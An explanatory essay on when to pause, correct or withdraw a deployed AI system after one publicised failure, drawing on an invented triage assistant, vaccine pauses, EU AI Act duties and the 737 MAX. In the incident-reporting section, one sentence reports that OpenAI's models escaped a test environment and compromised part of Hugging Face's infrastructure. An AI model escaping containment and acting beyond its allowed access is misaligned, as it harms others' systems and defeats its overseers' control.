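# When to withdraw a deployed AI system after a single vivid failure

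## The decision and why it is hard

A deployed AI system can do better on average than the alternative and still harm someone in a widely publicised way. Whoever is responsible for the system must then decide whether to leave it as it is, correct it, restrict it, suspend it or withdraw it permanently. Drug regulators and vaccine programmes have faced versions of this choice for decades, and it now arises with AI. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", although by the company's count they have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

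The choice is hard because the person the system harmed has a name and a family, while the people it spared appear only as a difference between two rates. Nobody can tell who was spared, including the people themselves.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and its numbers stay fixed throughout. A group of clinics uses an AI triage assistant, a program that asks patients about their symptoms and decides how urgently each of them needs care. It handles 400,000 consultations a year. It misses an emergency in 3 of every 10,000, meaning a patient who needed urgent treatment goes home or joins the ordinary queue. The realistic alternative, which is what the same patients would get without the assistant, misses 5 in every 10,000. One of the patients the assistant misses is a child, who dies, and the case leads the news.

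The yearly arithmetic is short:

- with the assistant, 400,000 × 3/10,000 = 120 missed emergencies;
- without it, 400,000 × 5/10,000 = 200 missed emergencies.

If these rates hold, withdrawing the assistant leads to 80 more missed emergencies a year, or about three every two weeks. The example includes no other harms, and not every miss is fatal, because some of these patients come back in time.

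The 80 is also a net figure, because the assistant and its alternative may miss different patients. Let *b* be the number of patients whom only the assistant misses, and *c* the number whom only the alternative would miss. Then *c* − *b* = 80, but *b* could be anywhere from 0 to 120. Removing the assistant would harm 80 patients and help no one if *b* is 0, but would help 120 patients and harm 200 others if *b* is 120. So the child's parents may be right that the old arrangement would have caught their child's illness, even though it would miss 80 more patients a year overall.

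### Identified and statistical victims

Researchers who study how people value lives call the two groups identified and statistical victims. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the contrast in 1968. He wrote that if people hear that a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, their donations will swamp the post office. If they hear that hospitals will decline without a sales tax, causing a few more preventable deaths, hardly anyone will donate. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) pair this passage with the case of Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old whose family received over $700,000 in donations when she was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987.

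Jenni and Loewenstein considered four explanations for the difference between people's reactions to identified and statistical victims. When they asked people to judge the importance of saving the victims in short written scenarios, the share of the group at risk that could be saved mattered most. The other explanations were that viewers see vivid details, such as the victim's photograph and weeping parents; that the identified victim's death is certain unless someone acts, while a statistical death is only probable; and that people judge the identified case after the event, when blame is already involved. In their air travel example, 120 deaths a year are few among the millions who fly, but after a plane crashes they are 120 out of the 120 on board. Similarly, the dead child in our example is one in 400,000 consultations, one in 120 expected misses, or one out of one, depending on the group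 a reader has in mind. Ratings of imaginary scenarios are weak evidence of what an official does under pressure, but they suggest that toning down the news coverage would not remove the effect.

Scholars disagree about whether people should resist the preference for helping identified victims. Jenni and Loewenstein cite the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who says that rescues of identified people defy even "risk-minimizing sense", and Allan Gibbard, who considers it immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved. Jenni and Loewenstein themselves think the answer depends on what causes the preference. They argue that favouring victims merely because they are familiar would mean "allowing media coverage to determine aid allocation".

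Gibbard's argument applies only when an identified person can still be saved, and here the child has already died. The patients whom withdrawal would protect and those it would harm are all statistical victims, but the child's name and photograph make only the first group feel like people. The death still matters to the decision, because it may be the first sign of a defect and because the family has a claim to an explanation whatever the rates turn out to be.

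### Terms and possible responses

A *vivid failure* is a single, widely publicized harm to an identifiable victim, whether or not it is typical of the system's overall record. The *harm of removal* is the harm caused by withdrawing a system. A *benefit-risk assessment* is a structured comparison of a product's benefits and harms with those of the alternatives, which may include using nothing.

Much depends on whether the failure was a residual error or a systematic fault. A *residual error* is a failure of the kind and frequency that people expected when they approved the system. With 120 misses a year, the clinics should expect one about every three days, and the child's case may be one of these. A *systematic fault* is a defect that produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. For instance, the assistant might misread one way of describing an infant's breathing every time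 a parent uses it.

The responses run from doing nothing to removal for good:

| Response | What happens | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Use continues as before | The clinics treat the death as one of the expected misses |
| Correction | The developer changes the system and use continues | The assistant now sends every infant with breathing trouble to a clinician |
| Restriction | Use continues, but not for some users, places, tasks or functions | The assistant no longer handles children under five |
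| Pause | A short halt, with a stated end or exit test, while people gather facts | The clinics switch it off for a week to examine the case |
| Suspension | A halt that lasts until the system meets stated conditions for return | It stays off until it passes a new test on childhood emergencies |
| Withdrawal | Removal from use with no plan to return | The clinics end the contract |

The legal definitions of "recall" and "withdrawal" differ from these everyday senses and from one law to the next. Under *Title 21* of the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), which covers food and drugs, a "recall" can mean repairing or relabeling a product without removing it, and a "market withdrawal" is a mild step for a minor violation or none. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines "withdrawal" as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" as getting it back,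 taking it out of service or disabling it. A clinic could therefore keep using a triage assistant that its developer had withdrawn in the European sense. When a company announces that it has "recalled" or "withdrawn" a system, patients may still be using it.

Actual responses are more varied than those in the table. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses reported in 6,893 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, using one media article per entry. They started from an existing taxonomy of risk mitigation and had to add four categories, including corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, and "Avoidance & Denial". About four in five of the classified entries contained at least one response in the added categories. The data cover responses reported in the press, some of which may be no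 more than promises. The researchers did not try to measure whether any response reduced harm, so the paper has no success rates to help someone choose between a restriction and a suspension.

### Who decides

Four kinds of decision-maker can act, and they differ in what they know and what they can do. The developer usually has data from every site and is often the only party able to change the software. The deploying organisation, here the clinics, can stop using the assistant tomorrow but sees only its own patients. A regulator can give orders to both, and so can a court once somebody brings a case.

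European law assigns explicit roles to the first three. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a developer with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under *Article 26*, deploying organisations must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use if they have reason to consider that a system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions. The paragraph of the article that sets this duty does not mention what patients would get in the meantime, although the 80 in the triage example depends on this. Under *Article 79*, a regulator with sufficient reason to suspect a risk first evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it can require correction, withdrawal or recall, and it can restrict or prohibit the system if the company does not act. *Article 82* also lets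 a regulator demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

The triage assistant would probably count as high-risk, because *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". But the duties of developers and deploying organisations do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on that list and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by existing product-safety laws. Until then, whether to withdraw the assistant depends largely on other laws and the organisations' own judgement.

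*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) provides some evidence about who halts AI systems in practice. Perez used two language models to code reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, and resolved their disagreements by rules fixed in advance. Nothing halted the system in 972 of 1,213 incidents. Of the 241 halts, private organisations decided 76, agencies 58 and courts 41. Infrastructure providers such as cloud companies cut off another 34, and automatic technical cut-offs stopped the remaining 32. In one of the private halts, Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist output.

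These figures are a poor guide to how often a vivid failure leads to removal. Perez was studying interruption, and the coding rules don't count a withdrawal after a completed harm as a halt. The 972 therefore include a shopping mall that withdrew its security robots days after one ran into a small child. But Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018 does count as a halt, so the distinction is not clear-cut. The breakdown by decision-maker is more useful. The largest group of halts came from private organisations that made the decision themselves.

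Perez, writing about injunctions against digital harms, points out that courts can grant relief only if a claimant recognises an injury and can afford to sue. The child's parents can be such claimants, but the 80 patients a year who would suffer from removal can't go to court beforehand, because none of them knows they will be among the 80.

### The two errors

Any of these decision-makers can go wrong by removing a system that does net good or keeping one that does net harm. In the example, the assistant does net harm if its true rate is above 5 misses per 10,000, the rate of the alternative. If its true rate is 3, removing it would lead to 80 more missed emergencies a year. If the rate is 7, the assistant misses 280 emergencies a year, 80 more than the alternative would.

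The two mistakes are equally large in that case, but one looks larger from outside. Critics of drug regulation have long made this point. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compares approving a harmful drug with refusing a beneficial one. According to the page, the harmful drug's victims are traceable and might appear on television, while the victims of a refusal are "scarcely even acknowledged in the abstract". The page also claims that only wrongful approval corrects itself, presumably because injuries come to light and missed cures never do.

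That claim only partly applies to withdrawal. Because a deployed system leaves a record, clinics that removed the assistant and kept counting missed emergencies would see them rise from about 120 a year towards 200. But an organisation that has just dealt with a scandal has little reason to keep counting. A bad system may also go unnoticed while in use, because no clinician can tell from daily experience whether an assistant misses 3 patients in 10,000 or 7.

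Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to errors of commission, harms that follow from what it does, compared with errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes the bias worse. With a deployed system, these two pressures push in opposite directions. Removing a triage assistant is an act, just as approving a drug is, so a decision-maker who feared only errors of commission would be inclined to leave the assistant running. The wish to avoid blame favours removal, because an official who keeps the assistant will have to answer for it if a second child dies, whereas nobody will trace 80 scattered misses back to an official who withdrew it. Once a case has led the news, blame is probably the stronger pressure, especially if people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other, which psychologists have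 tested in experiments.

Removal may still be right in a given case even if there is an incentive to remove too much. The figure of 80 depends on two rates, and the child's death is a reason to check both.

### The questions, in order

The decision breaks down into seven questions. Their order matters because an early answer can change or settle the later ones. For example, if the developer can find and repair the fault within days, there may be little left to decide.

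1. Should the clinics pause the assistant while they find out what happened? They must answer this before they know much else, and patients need care during the pause as well.
2. What failed? The death may be a residual error or the first visible result of a systematic fault, and the cause may lie in the software, in the clinic's use of it or in both.
3. How often will it happen? The clinics approved the assistant on the strength of 3 misses per 10,000, and they need to know whether they can still believe that number.
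4. Compared with what? The alternative's 5 per 10,000 must describe what these patients would really get, which for some of them may be no consultation at all.
5. How should the decision-maker weigh the harms against the benefits, and should a death that a machine causes count for more than one that follows from a person's mistake?
6. Whose consent and trust count? The patients who bear the risk may not be the ones who gain most, and some may stop seeking care if the assistant stays, or if it goes.
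7. Which response fits the answers: no change, correction, restriction, suspension or withdrawal?

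## The first days: whether to pause while the facts are found

On the morning the child's death leads the news, the clinics know that the assistant missed one emergency. They don't know why, or whether it will miss another in the same way. They can leave it running or switch it off while they investigate. If the rates from approval still hold, switching it off for two weeks would lead to about 3 extra missed emergencies (80 × 2/52).

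### What a pause buys

To decide whether to pause, decision theorists would consider the *value of information*, which is how much better someone can expect to do by learning a fact before choosing. A fact has no such value if it could not change the choice.

Suppose the clinics think there is a 90% chance that the assistant still misses 3 patients in 10,000, and a 10% chance that something has gone wrong and it now misses 7. The alternative misses 5. Suppose too that a two-week investigation would establish which rate is correct. The table compares the clinics' options over the next year.

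| What the clinics do | Missed emergencies they can expect to avoid, compared with withdrawing the assistant today |
|---|---|
| Keep the assistant and never investigate | 64 |
| Pause for two weeks, then act on the findings | 69 |
| Investigate for two weeks with the assistant running, then act on the findings | 72 |

The 64 is 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 80. Investigating improves on it because the clinics would drop the assistant in the one case in ten where it does net harm. Pausing in the meantime reduces that gain, and if the answer took more than about six weeks, patients would do worse than if nobody had investigated. If the clinics would keep the assistant whatever they found, the pause would cause 2 or 3 missed emergencies and bring no benefit.

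With these numbers the clinics should investigate but not pause. That could change if they can't get the facts while the assistant runs, for instance because each day's use overwrites the records they need, or if the possible fault is much worse than 7 in 10,000. If a fault had pushed the rate to 20, two weeks of continued use would mean 23 more missed emergencies than the alternative, and a pause would be worthwhile once the chance of such a fault passed about 12%. For a fault that only raised the rate to 7, the chance would have to pass 50%. The clinics therefore have a good reason to pause if the software had a major update the week before the death, and a reason to keep going if the same version has run steadily for three years.

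A pause is also a poor way to learn how often the assistant fails, because it stops the consultations that would show this. The clinics can still replay old cases during the pause, and they will keep hearing about patients the assistant had already sent home.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

US health agencies faced this choice in April 2021 with Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, also sold as Janssen. On 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use after six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened over the next ten days.

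By 21 April, physicians at the two agencies had confirmed 15 cases of the wider syndrome, which includes clots elsewhere in the body, among about 7.98 million doses. Three patients had died and four were still in intensive care. All 15 were women, 13 of them under 50. The reporting rate was 7.0 cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49, compared with 0.9 among older women. Symptoms began a median of eight days after vaccination, so people vaccinated before the pause could still fall ill during it. That gave the agencies more cases to study without more vaccinations. It also made it urgent to tell doctors not to give these patients heparin, a common treatment for clots. The CDC issued an alert about suspected cases on the day the pause began. It could have done so without a pause, but the pause probably led more doctors to read the alert.

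The agencies' advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, met on 14 and 23 April. The CDC's analysts gave them estimates of what a million doses would do over one month in each group:

| Per million doses | Women 18–49 | Women 50 and over | Men 18–49 | Men 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 hospital admissions prevented | 297 | 2,454 | 272 | 2,821 |
| Intensive care admissions prevented | 56 | 661 | 51 | 760 |
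| COVID-19 deaths prevented | 6 | 394 | 6 | 471 |
| Clotting cases expected | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer was obvious for older people, but the balance was much closer for younger women. If a fifth of clotting cases are fatal, as in the first 15, seven cases mean one or two deaths, compared with six deaths that the vaccine prevents.

These estimates compare vaccination with no vaccination. A woman of 30 who could get an mRNA vaccine the same week had a better option, because the CDC had no reports of the brain clots with low platelets after either mRNA vaccine. But health departments had been using the single-dose vaccine for people they might not reach twice. In a CDC telephone survey, 68% of the departments had directed it to homeless people and 64% to homebound people.

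The committee considered recommending the vaccine only for people aged 50 and over. According to the CDC's model, which assumed that mRNA vaccination continued, resuming for all adults at half the earlier pace would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths in six months and cause about 26 clotting cases. Resuming only for the over-50s would prevent 54 to 257 deaths and cause two clotting cases. On 23 April the committee voted 10–4 to recommend the vaccine for all adults again, and the FDA added a warning about clots, primarily in women under 50. The four who voted no said they wanted stronger language about the risk to those women.

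The same model gives a rough estimate of the harm done by the pause. At the earlier pace, people would have received about a million doses in those ten days. If everyone who missed one had stayed unvaccinated, the model's averages imply some 60 to 160 extra deaths, compared with about three clotting cases avoided. The actual toll was lower to the extent that people took another vaccine or came back later. The agencies learned who was at risk, which patients could then consider when choosing a vaccine, but their recommendation was the same after the pause as before it.

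In December 2021 the committee advised people to choose an mRNA vaccine over Johnson & Johnson's where they could, and in May 2022 the FDA limited the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to adults who could not get or would not accept another one. By then other vaccines were plentiful in the United States, so few people needed to take even a very small risk of clots.

### What the pause did to confidence

MacNeil and colleagues report that in early polls, willingness to take the paused vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by 19 April, while willingness to take an mRNA vaccine was between 56% and 68%. Results on vaccination in general were mixed. In one poll, 40% of respondents said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier, but in another, about half of unvaccinated respondents said the pause had made them less likely to accept any brand.

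Later work found less damage. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* used two large internet surveys of US adults, covering the weeks before, during and after the pause. Hesitancy among unvaccinated people was rising before the pause, kept rising during it and then levelled off. People's reactions depended on how much they trusted the health authorities, and those whom the pause put off were less inclined towards every vaccine. The researchers concluded that the pause was "unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccine uptake". Surveys like these can't separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the news about clots, which would have spread anyway. In the Philippines, by contrast, confidence in vaccines fell sharply after the government halted its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, in 2017.

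The evidence is consistent with the pause badly hurting the Johnson & Johnson vaccine but doing little harm to vaccination as a whole. A similar drop in use of the assistant would still matter to the clinics. If use fell after a restart by the same proportion as willingness to take that vaccine, and the patients who left went back to the old arrangement, the assistant would prevent about 31 missed emergencies a year instead of 80. That loss of about 49 would be far larger than the 3 from the pause itself, although some of those patients would have left over the child's death anyway.

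### The AstraZeneca suspensions

European governments had faced a similar decision a month earlier. By 16 March 2021, 17 EU member states had suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, a study of the early roll-out in 28 European countries. Reports of 30 clotting events among about 5 million recipients prompted the suspensions, according to Jain and Lorgelly (2022) in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, opened an investigation on 11 March. On 18 March it declared the vaccine safe to use and said its benefits outweighed its risks. Most of the pauses lasted about a week.

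The regulator answered quickly, and researchers have since linked the vaccine to very rare clots with low platelets, so the governments had reacted to a real signal. Whether they were right to stop vaccinating still depends on how much harm the delay did, which varied from country to country. *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* sets out a way to estimate that harm, starting with how many people a suspension delays and how likely they are to die in the meantime. The count of people delayed should include those whom the suspension makes reluctant to be vaccinated later. A week's halt could therefore lead to many deaths in a country with a large outbreak and little other vaccine, but very few in a country with a small outbreak and other vaccines in stock.

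Denmark and Norway never resumed. Both had other vaccines to offer, and both governments announced a decision to stop, so these were deliberate withdrawals.

The two episodes also differ in who decided to pause. In the United States, two federal agencies jointly recommended a pause, and a single committee reviewed their recommendation in public. In Europe, each government acted on its own, often before the regulator had judged the evidence. If a developer's assistant runs in several hospital groups, some could similarly pause because others have.

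### How to run a pause

Whether or not the clinics pause, they should first save the evidence, including the child's consultation as the assistant received it, the assistant's answer, what staff saw on their screens, and the exact software version and settings. If another company hosts the underlying model, the developer should ask that company to keep the version available, because a routine update could make the failure impossible to reproduce. For the same reason, the developer should save a copy of the faulty system before releasing a fix.

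The clinics' next job is to look for other patients in danger. They can search the last few days' records for children the assistant sent home after similar descriptions, and phone their parents. This serves the same purpose as the warning about heparin, and it may do more good than the pause.

Then they should pause as little of the system as they safely can. European authorities at first withdrew a single batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine. If the child's case points to infants with breathing trouble, the clinics can send those patients straight to a nurse and leave the assistant on for everyone else. Suppose children under five make up a tenth of consultations and the usual rates apply to them. Pausing only for them would lead to about 0.3 missed emergencies in two weeks, compared with 3 for a full pause. A partial pause works only if the clinics can tell which cases are affected, and they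 may have to guess on the first day.

Patients also need to know what to do instead. A full two-week pause displaces about 15,400 consultations, and the alternative's rate of 5 misses per 10,000 holds only if somebody is there to handle them. If an overstretched telephone line missed 10 in 10,000, the pause would add about 11 missed emergencies. The clinics should have the staffing plan and the announcement ready before anything goes wrong. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* notes that US officials had to decide what to tell the public about the Johnson & Johnson pause "under extreme time pressure".

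Finally, the announcement should give an end date or a test for ending the pause, and name the person who will decide. For example, the developer could rerun 500 stored consultations about infants' breathing, and the assistant would return if clinicians found no repeat of the error. The clinics should also say in advance what they will do if they still don't have an answer by the end date. They could, for instance, bring the assistant back for everyone except small children.

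### Duties to report

The clinics and the developer may also have to tell a regulator. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73* of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits run from the day it becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in general;
- 10 days if someone has died, with the duty starting as soon as the developer suspects a causal link;
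- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

The first report may be incomplete. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authorities have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering the system restricted or withdrawn under the Act.

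A clinic that identifies a serious incident must tell the developer first and then the authority. If the clinic can't reach the developer, the duty to report passes to the clinic. Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, a developer counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

These duties probably don't bind anyone in December 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, and the European Union didn't include the article among the provisions it postponed this year. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them won't apply to the triage assistant until December 2027. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, also reads the law as not yet requiring reports on high-risk systems. Even after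 December 2027, the Act will cover a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The EU already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that in July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI disclosed this to the Office. The duty falls on the company that makes the model, so a firm that builds a triage assistant on top of it would not normally have to report.

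Medical device law matters more in health care. If the assistant is a medical device, Article 73 will require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries come under the EU's medical device regulation, which already applies and also allows at most 10 days to report a death. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 803 gives a device manufacturer 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The limit drops to 5 working days when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals and many outpatient facilities, but not doctors' offices, must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days.

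### How pauses go wrong

The most serious danger is that a pause becomes a withdrawal without anyone deciding on it. If the developer still can't explain the child's death when the two weeks end, the assistant stays off unless someone signs for a restart. Each extra week means about 1.5 more missed emergencies if the approval rates hold, and after a few months the staff have adapted, the contract is up for renewal and nobody is considering a restart any more. The clinics can guard against this by making it as hard to extend the pause as to end it. Whoever wants more time should have to give reasons in writing, set a new date and estimate how many missed emergencies the pause has caused so far.

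A public promise to keep the assistant off "until we know it is safe" would also make the pause indefinite, because no investigation will show that the assistant never misses an emergency. The approval figures already allow for 120 misses a year.

Clinics can also pause too readily. If one in ten of those 120 misses reached the news and each led to a two-week pause, the assistant would be off for 24 weeks of the year, resulting in about 37 extra missed emergencies. Publicity is a reason to investigate a case quickly, but not to pause the assistant without some sign of a fault, such as a second similar case, a recent software change or an error that recurs when engineers rerun the consultation.

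## Finding the cause and whether it will recur

The clinics can learn little about next year from a single miss, but they could learn much more from its cause. If the death resulted from a residual error, the forecast stays at 120 missed emergencies a year. If it resulted from a systematic fault, the clinics can estimate how often the same failure will recur.

Suppose that in 200 consultations a year, a parent describes an infant's breathing in a way that the assistant misreads. Forty of these infants need urgent care, and the assistant sends 38 of them home. The effect on the yearly total of missed emergencies depends on when the fault appeared. If it appeared after approval, the assistant now misses about 158 a year instead of 120. If it was there from the start, the 120 already includes these 38, and repairing the fault would cut the total to 82.

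Both 120 and 158 are below the alternative's 200, so the fault alone would not justify withdrawal. But the assistant is dangerous for these 40 infants, and the clinics can identify them in advance, unlike the victims of residual errors.

When one nurse misjudges a child, other nurses may not make the same mistake, but every copy of the assistant will. The developer can, however, repair every copy at once. If the developer supplies ten groups of clinics of the same size, the fault leads to 380 missed emergencies a year, but each group sees at most 38 of them and may hear of only one. The clinics should therefore tell the developer about the death even if they think it was bad luck.

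### Five possible findings

An investigation of the child's death could reach any of these conclusions:

| Finding | In the triage example | What to expect if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Residual error | The symptoms were unusual, and the assistant handles nearly identical cases correctly | About 120 misses a year, as before |
| Systematic fault | The assistant misreads one way of describing an infant's breathing | The same miss whenever a parent uses those words |
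| Fault introduced by an update | The previous version would have sent the child to hospital | New misses on top of the 120, starting on the day of the update |
| Use outside the intended purpose | The developer tested the assistant on adults, and a clinic switched it on for children | Misses at a rate that nobody has measured |
| Failure of the human check | A nurse was supposed to review the advice and approved it unread | More of the assistant's errors reach patients |

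A fault from an update is also systematic, but it has its own row because the approval figures no longer describe the system in use. It is often the easiest to deal with, since the clinics may be able to restore the old version the same day.

If the people checking the assistant's work stop catching its errors, it can become worse than the alternative without any change to the software. Suppose the 3 misses per 10,000 are what remain after nurses catch half of the assistant's errors. If the nurses stop reading what they approve, the rate doubles to 6, and the clinics miss 240 emergencies a year instead of 120.

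More than one finding can be true of the same death. "Residual error" is the most convenient conclusion for everyone involved, because nobody has to change anything. Investigators should reach it only after looking for a pattern and finding none.

### How to review the case

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they go through a patient's death or injury together in order to learn from it, without assigning blame. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, adapt this practice to failures of AI in health care. Their review has five steps:

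1. Someone detects the failure, for example through a clinician's report, a check of patient records or routine monitoring.
2. Frontline staff fill in a standard form. Its twelve fields include what the AI received, what it answered, what a safe answer would have been and what harm followed or could have followed.
3. Staff preserve the evidence, as the clinics should already have done on the first day. Investigators can then add what frontline staff can't be expected to know, such as the system's settings and whether monitoring should have caught the problem.
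4. A group with clinical, technical and patient-safety expertise reconstructs the case and classifies it.
5. The group assigns each corrective action to a named person with a deadline, and checks later that it happened.

The classification has four parts. The *trigger* is the condition that exposed the weakness, the *mechanism* is how the system or the work around it produced the risk, the *clinical pathway* is how this affected the patient's care, and the *corrective action* is the remedy. In one of the paper's examples, somebody with the patient plays down the symptoms (trigger), the AI gives this reassurance too much weight (mechanism), and it rates the case as less urgent than it is (clinical pathway). The corrective action is to test the AI on more statements of this kind and add a rule that passes such cases to a person.

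Mui and colleagues want reviewers to follow the case from the patient's first words to the final action and note each point at which risk entered, rather than blame the AI or the clinician alone. This helps distinguish several of the five findings. The investigators' form includes both the approved and the actual use, which would reveal a clinic that had switched on an adult system for children. It also includes the exact version, which would point to an update.

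The scheme is weaker on recurrence. A mechanism such as "failure to recognise a drug interaction" describes what went wrong, but the model might make that mistake every time or once in a thousand attempts. The researchers demonstrated the scheme on unsafe advice that commercial models had given for five invented patients. In one case, a model recommended a daily dose of methotrexate, an arthritis drug that the patient should have taken weekly. The paper prints one answer for each patient, so readers can't tell whether the model would repeat it. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both are authors of the paper and the errors were easy to spot. The researchers say that hospitals still need to try the scheme on real cases.

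Mui and colleagues want the review group to be independent of the developer and to have the authority to order changes. They note that in the United States such reviews may qualify for legal protections that encourage staff to speak openly. Those protections could also keep the findings from the child's parents, so the clinics should plan a separate account for the family.

### Replaying the failure

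The assistant's developer can rerun the child's consultation on the same version as often as it likes to see whether the failure recurs. Doctors could not run a similar test on a woman who developed clots after vaccination, because they could not return her body to its earlier state and give her the same vaccine again.

One rerun is not enough, because many AI models choose their words partly at random. If the assistant sends the child home in 190 of 200 reruns, it has a systematic fault. If it does so once in 200, the child was probably unlucky. The clinics should treat even 60 in 200 as a fault, because they know which patients are at risk and nearly a third of them would get the wrong answer.

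Engineers can then change one detail at a time, such as the child's age, the parent's wording or a remark that a grandparent thinks it is only a cold. Once they know which details matter, they can search past consultations for the same conditions and estimate the harm:

expected misses a year = matching consultations × share that are emergencies × failure rate in reruns

The numbers above give 200 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 38. Running the same consultations on the previous version would show whether an update caused the failure.

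This kind of testing can mislead in two ways. Engineers who try hundreds of variants will find a few that fail unusually often by chance, so they should confirm any pattern on new cases. A repair that covers only the child's exact words will pass the replay but leave most of the fault in place.

Mui and colleagues point out that the version, hidden instructions or logs needed to replay a case may be missing, especially when an outside company controls the software. They recommend finishing the review anyway and recording the gap as a weakness to correct. The clinics could not then rule out a systematic fault, so they should not call the death a residual error merely because they found no other explanation.

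A replay also can't show whether a nurse would have noticed the error on a busy evening. Adding nurses to the replay wouldn't fix this, because a nurse who knows about the test will read more carefully than usual. To find out, the clinics need interviews, or records of how long nurses spend on each case before approving it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

After finding a systematic fault, those responsible must still decide what to do until it is repaired. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identified a dangerous fault within days of a crash and let other aircraft of the same model keep flying while the manufacturer worked on a fix.

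Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so if that sensor was wrong, the software would push the nose down anyway, and would do so again five seconds after each time the pilots corrected it. On the Lion Air flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

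According to its own later account (FAA, 2020), the FAA received an analysis of the flight recorder on 4 November and issued an emergency directive three days later. It told crews to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS moves, which included switching off the stabilizer's motor. The FAA was confident in this procedure because the same aircraft had developed the same problem on its previous flight, and the pilots had switched off the motor and landed safely. It concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could cope, although one of the two crews that had faced the problem by then had crashed.

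On 3 December, FAA staff completed a risk analysis estimating that, without a repair to MCAS, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the estimate covered 30 years and over 2,900 deaths, and already assumed that the directive was in force. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the period as about 45 years. Republicans on the committee did not endorse its report, although the estimate comes from the FAA's own document. Their senior member said the Democrats had started from their conclusion and "worked backwards", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

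The head of the FAA said the analysis that estimated 15 crashes was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to repair MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019, and Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing was aiming for 12 April. The risk over such a short period looked low, even though 15 crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground the aircraft. If the risk is spread evenly, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of nearly 400 would fly for about 240 aircraft-years between December and July, so the chance of another crash before the repair would be about 1 in 40.

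That figure depends on an assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly, and it rises in proportion to the failure rate. If 10 in 100 failed, the chance of a crash before July would be more than 1 in 5. If half failed, as one of the two crews that the FAA knew about had, the FAA should have expected at least one crash. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they didn't support an assumption of 1%.

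Boeing had further evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had noted the test in at least six internal documents, but found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it.

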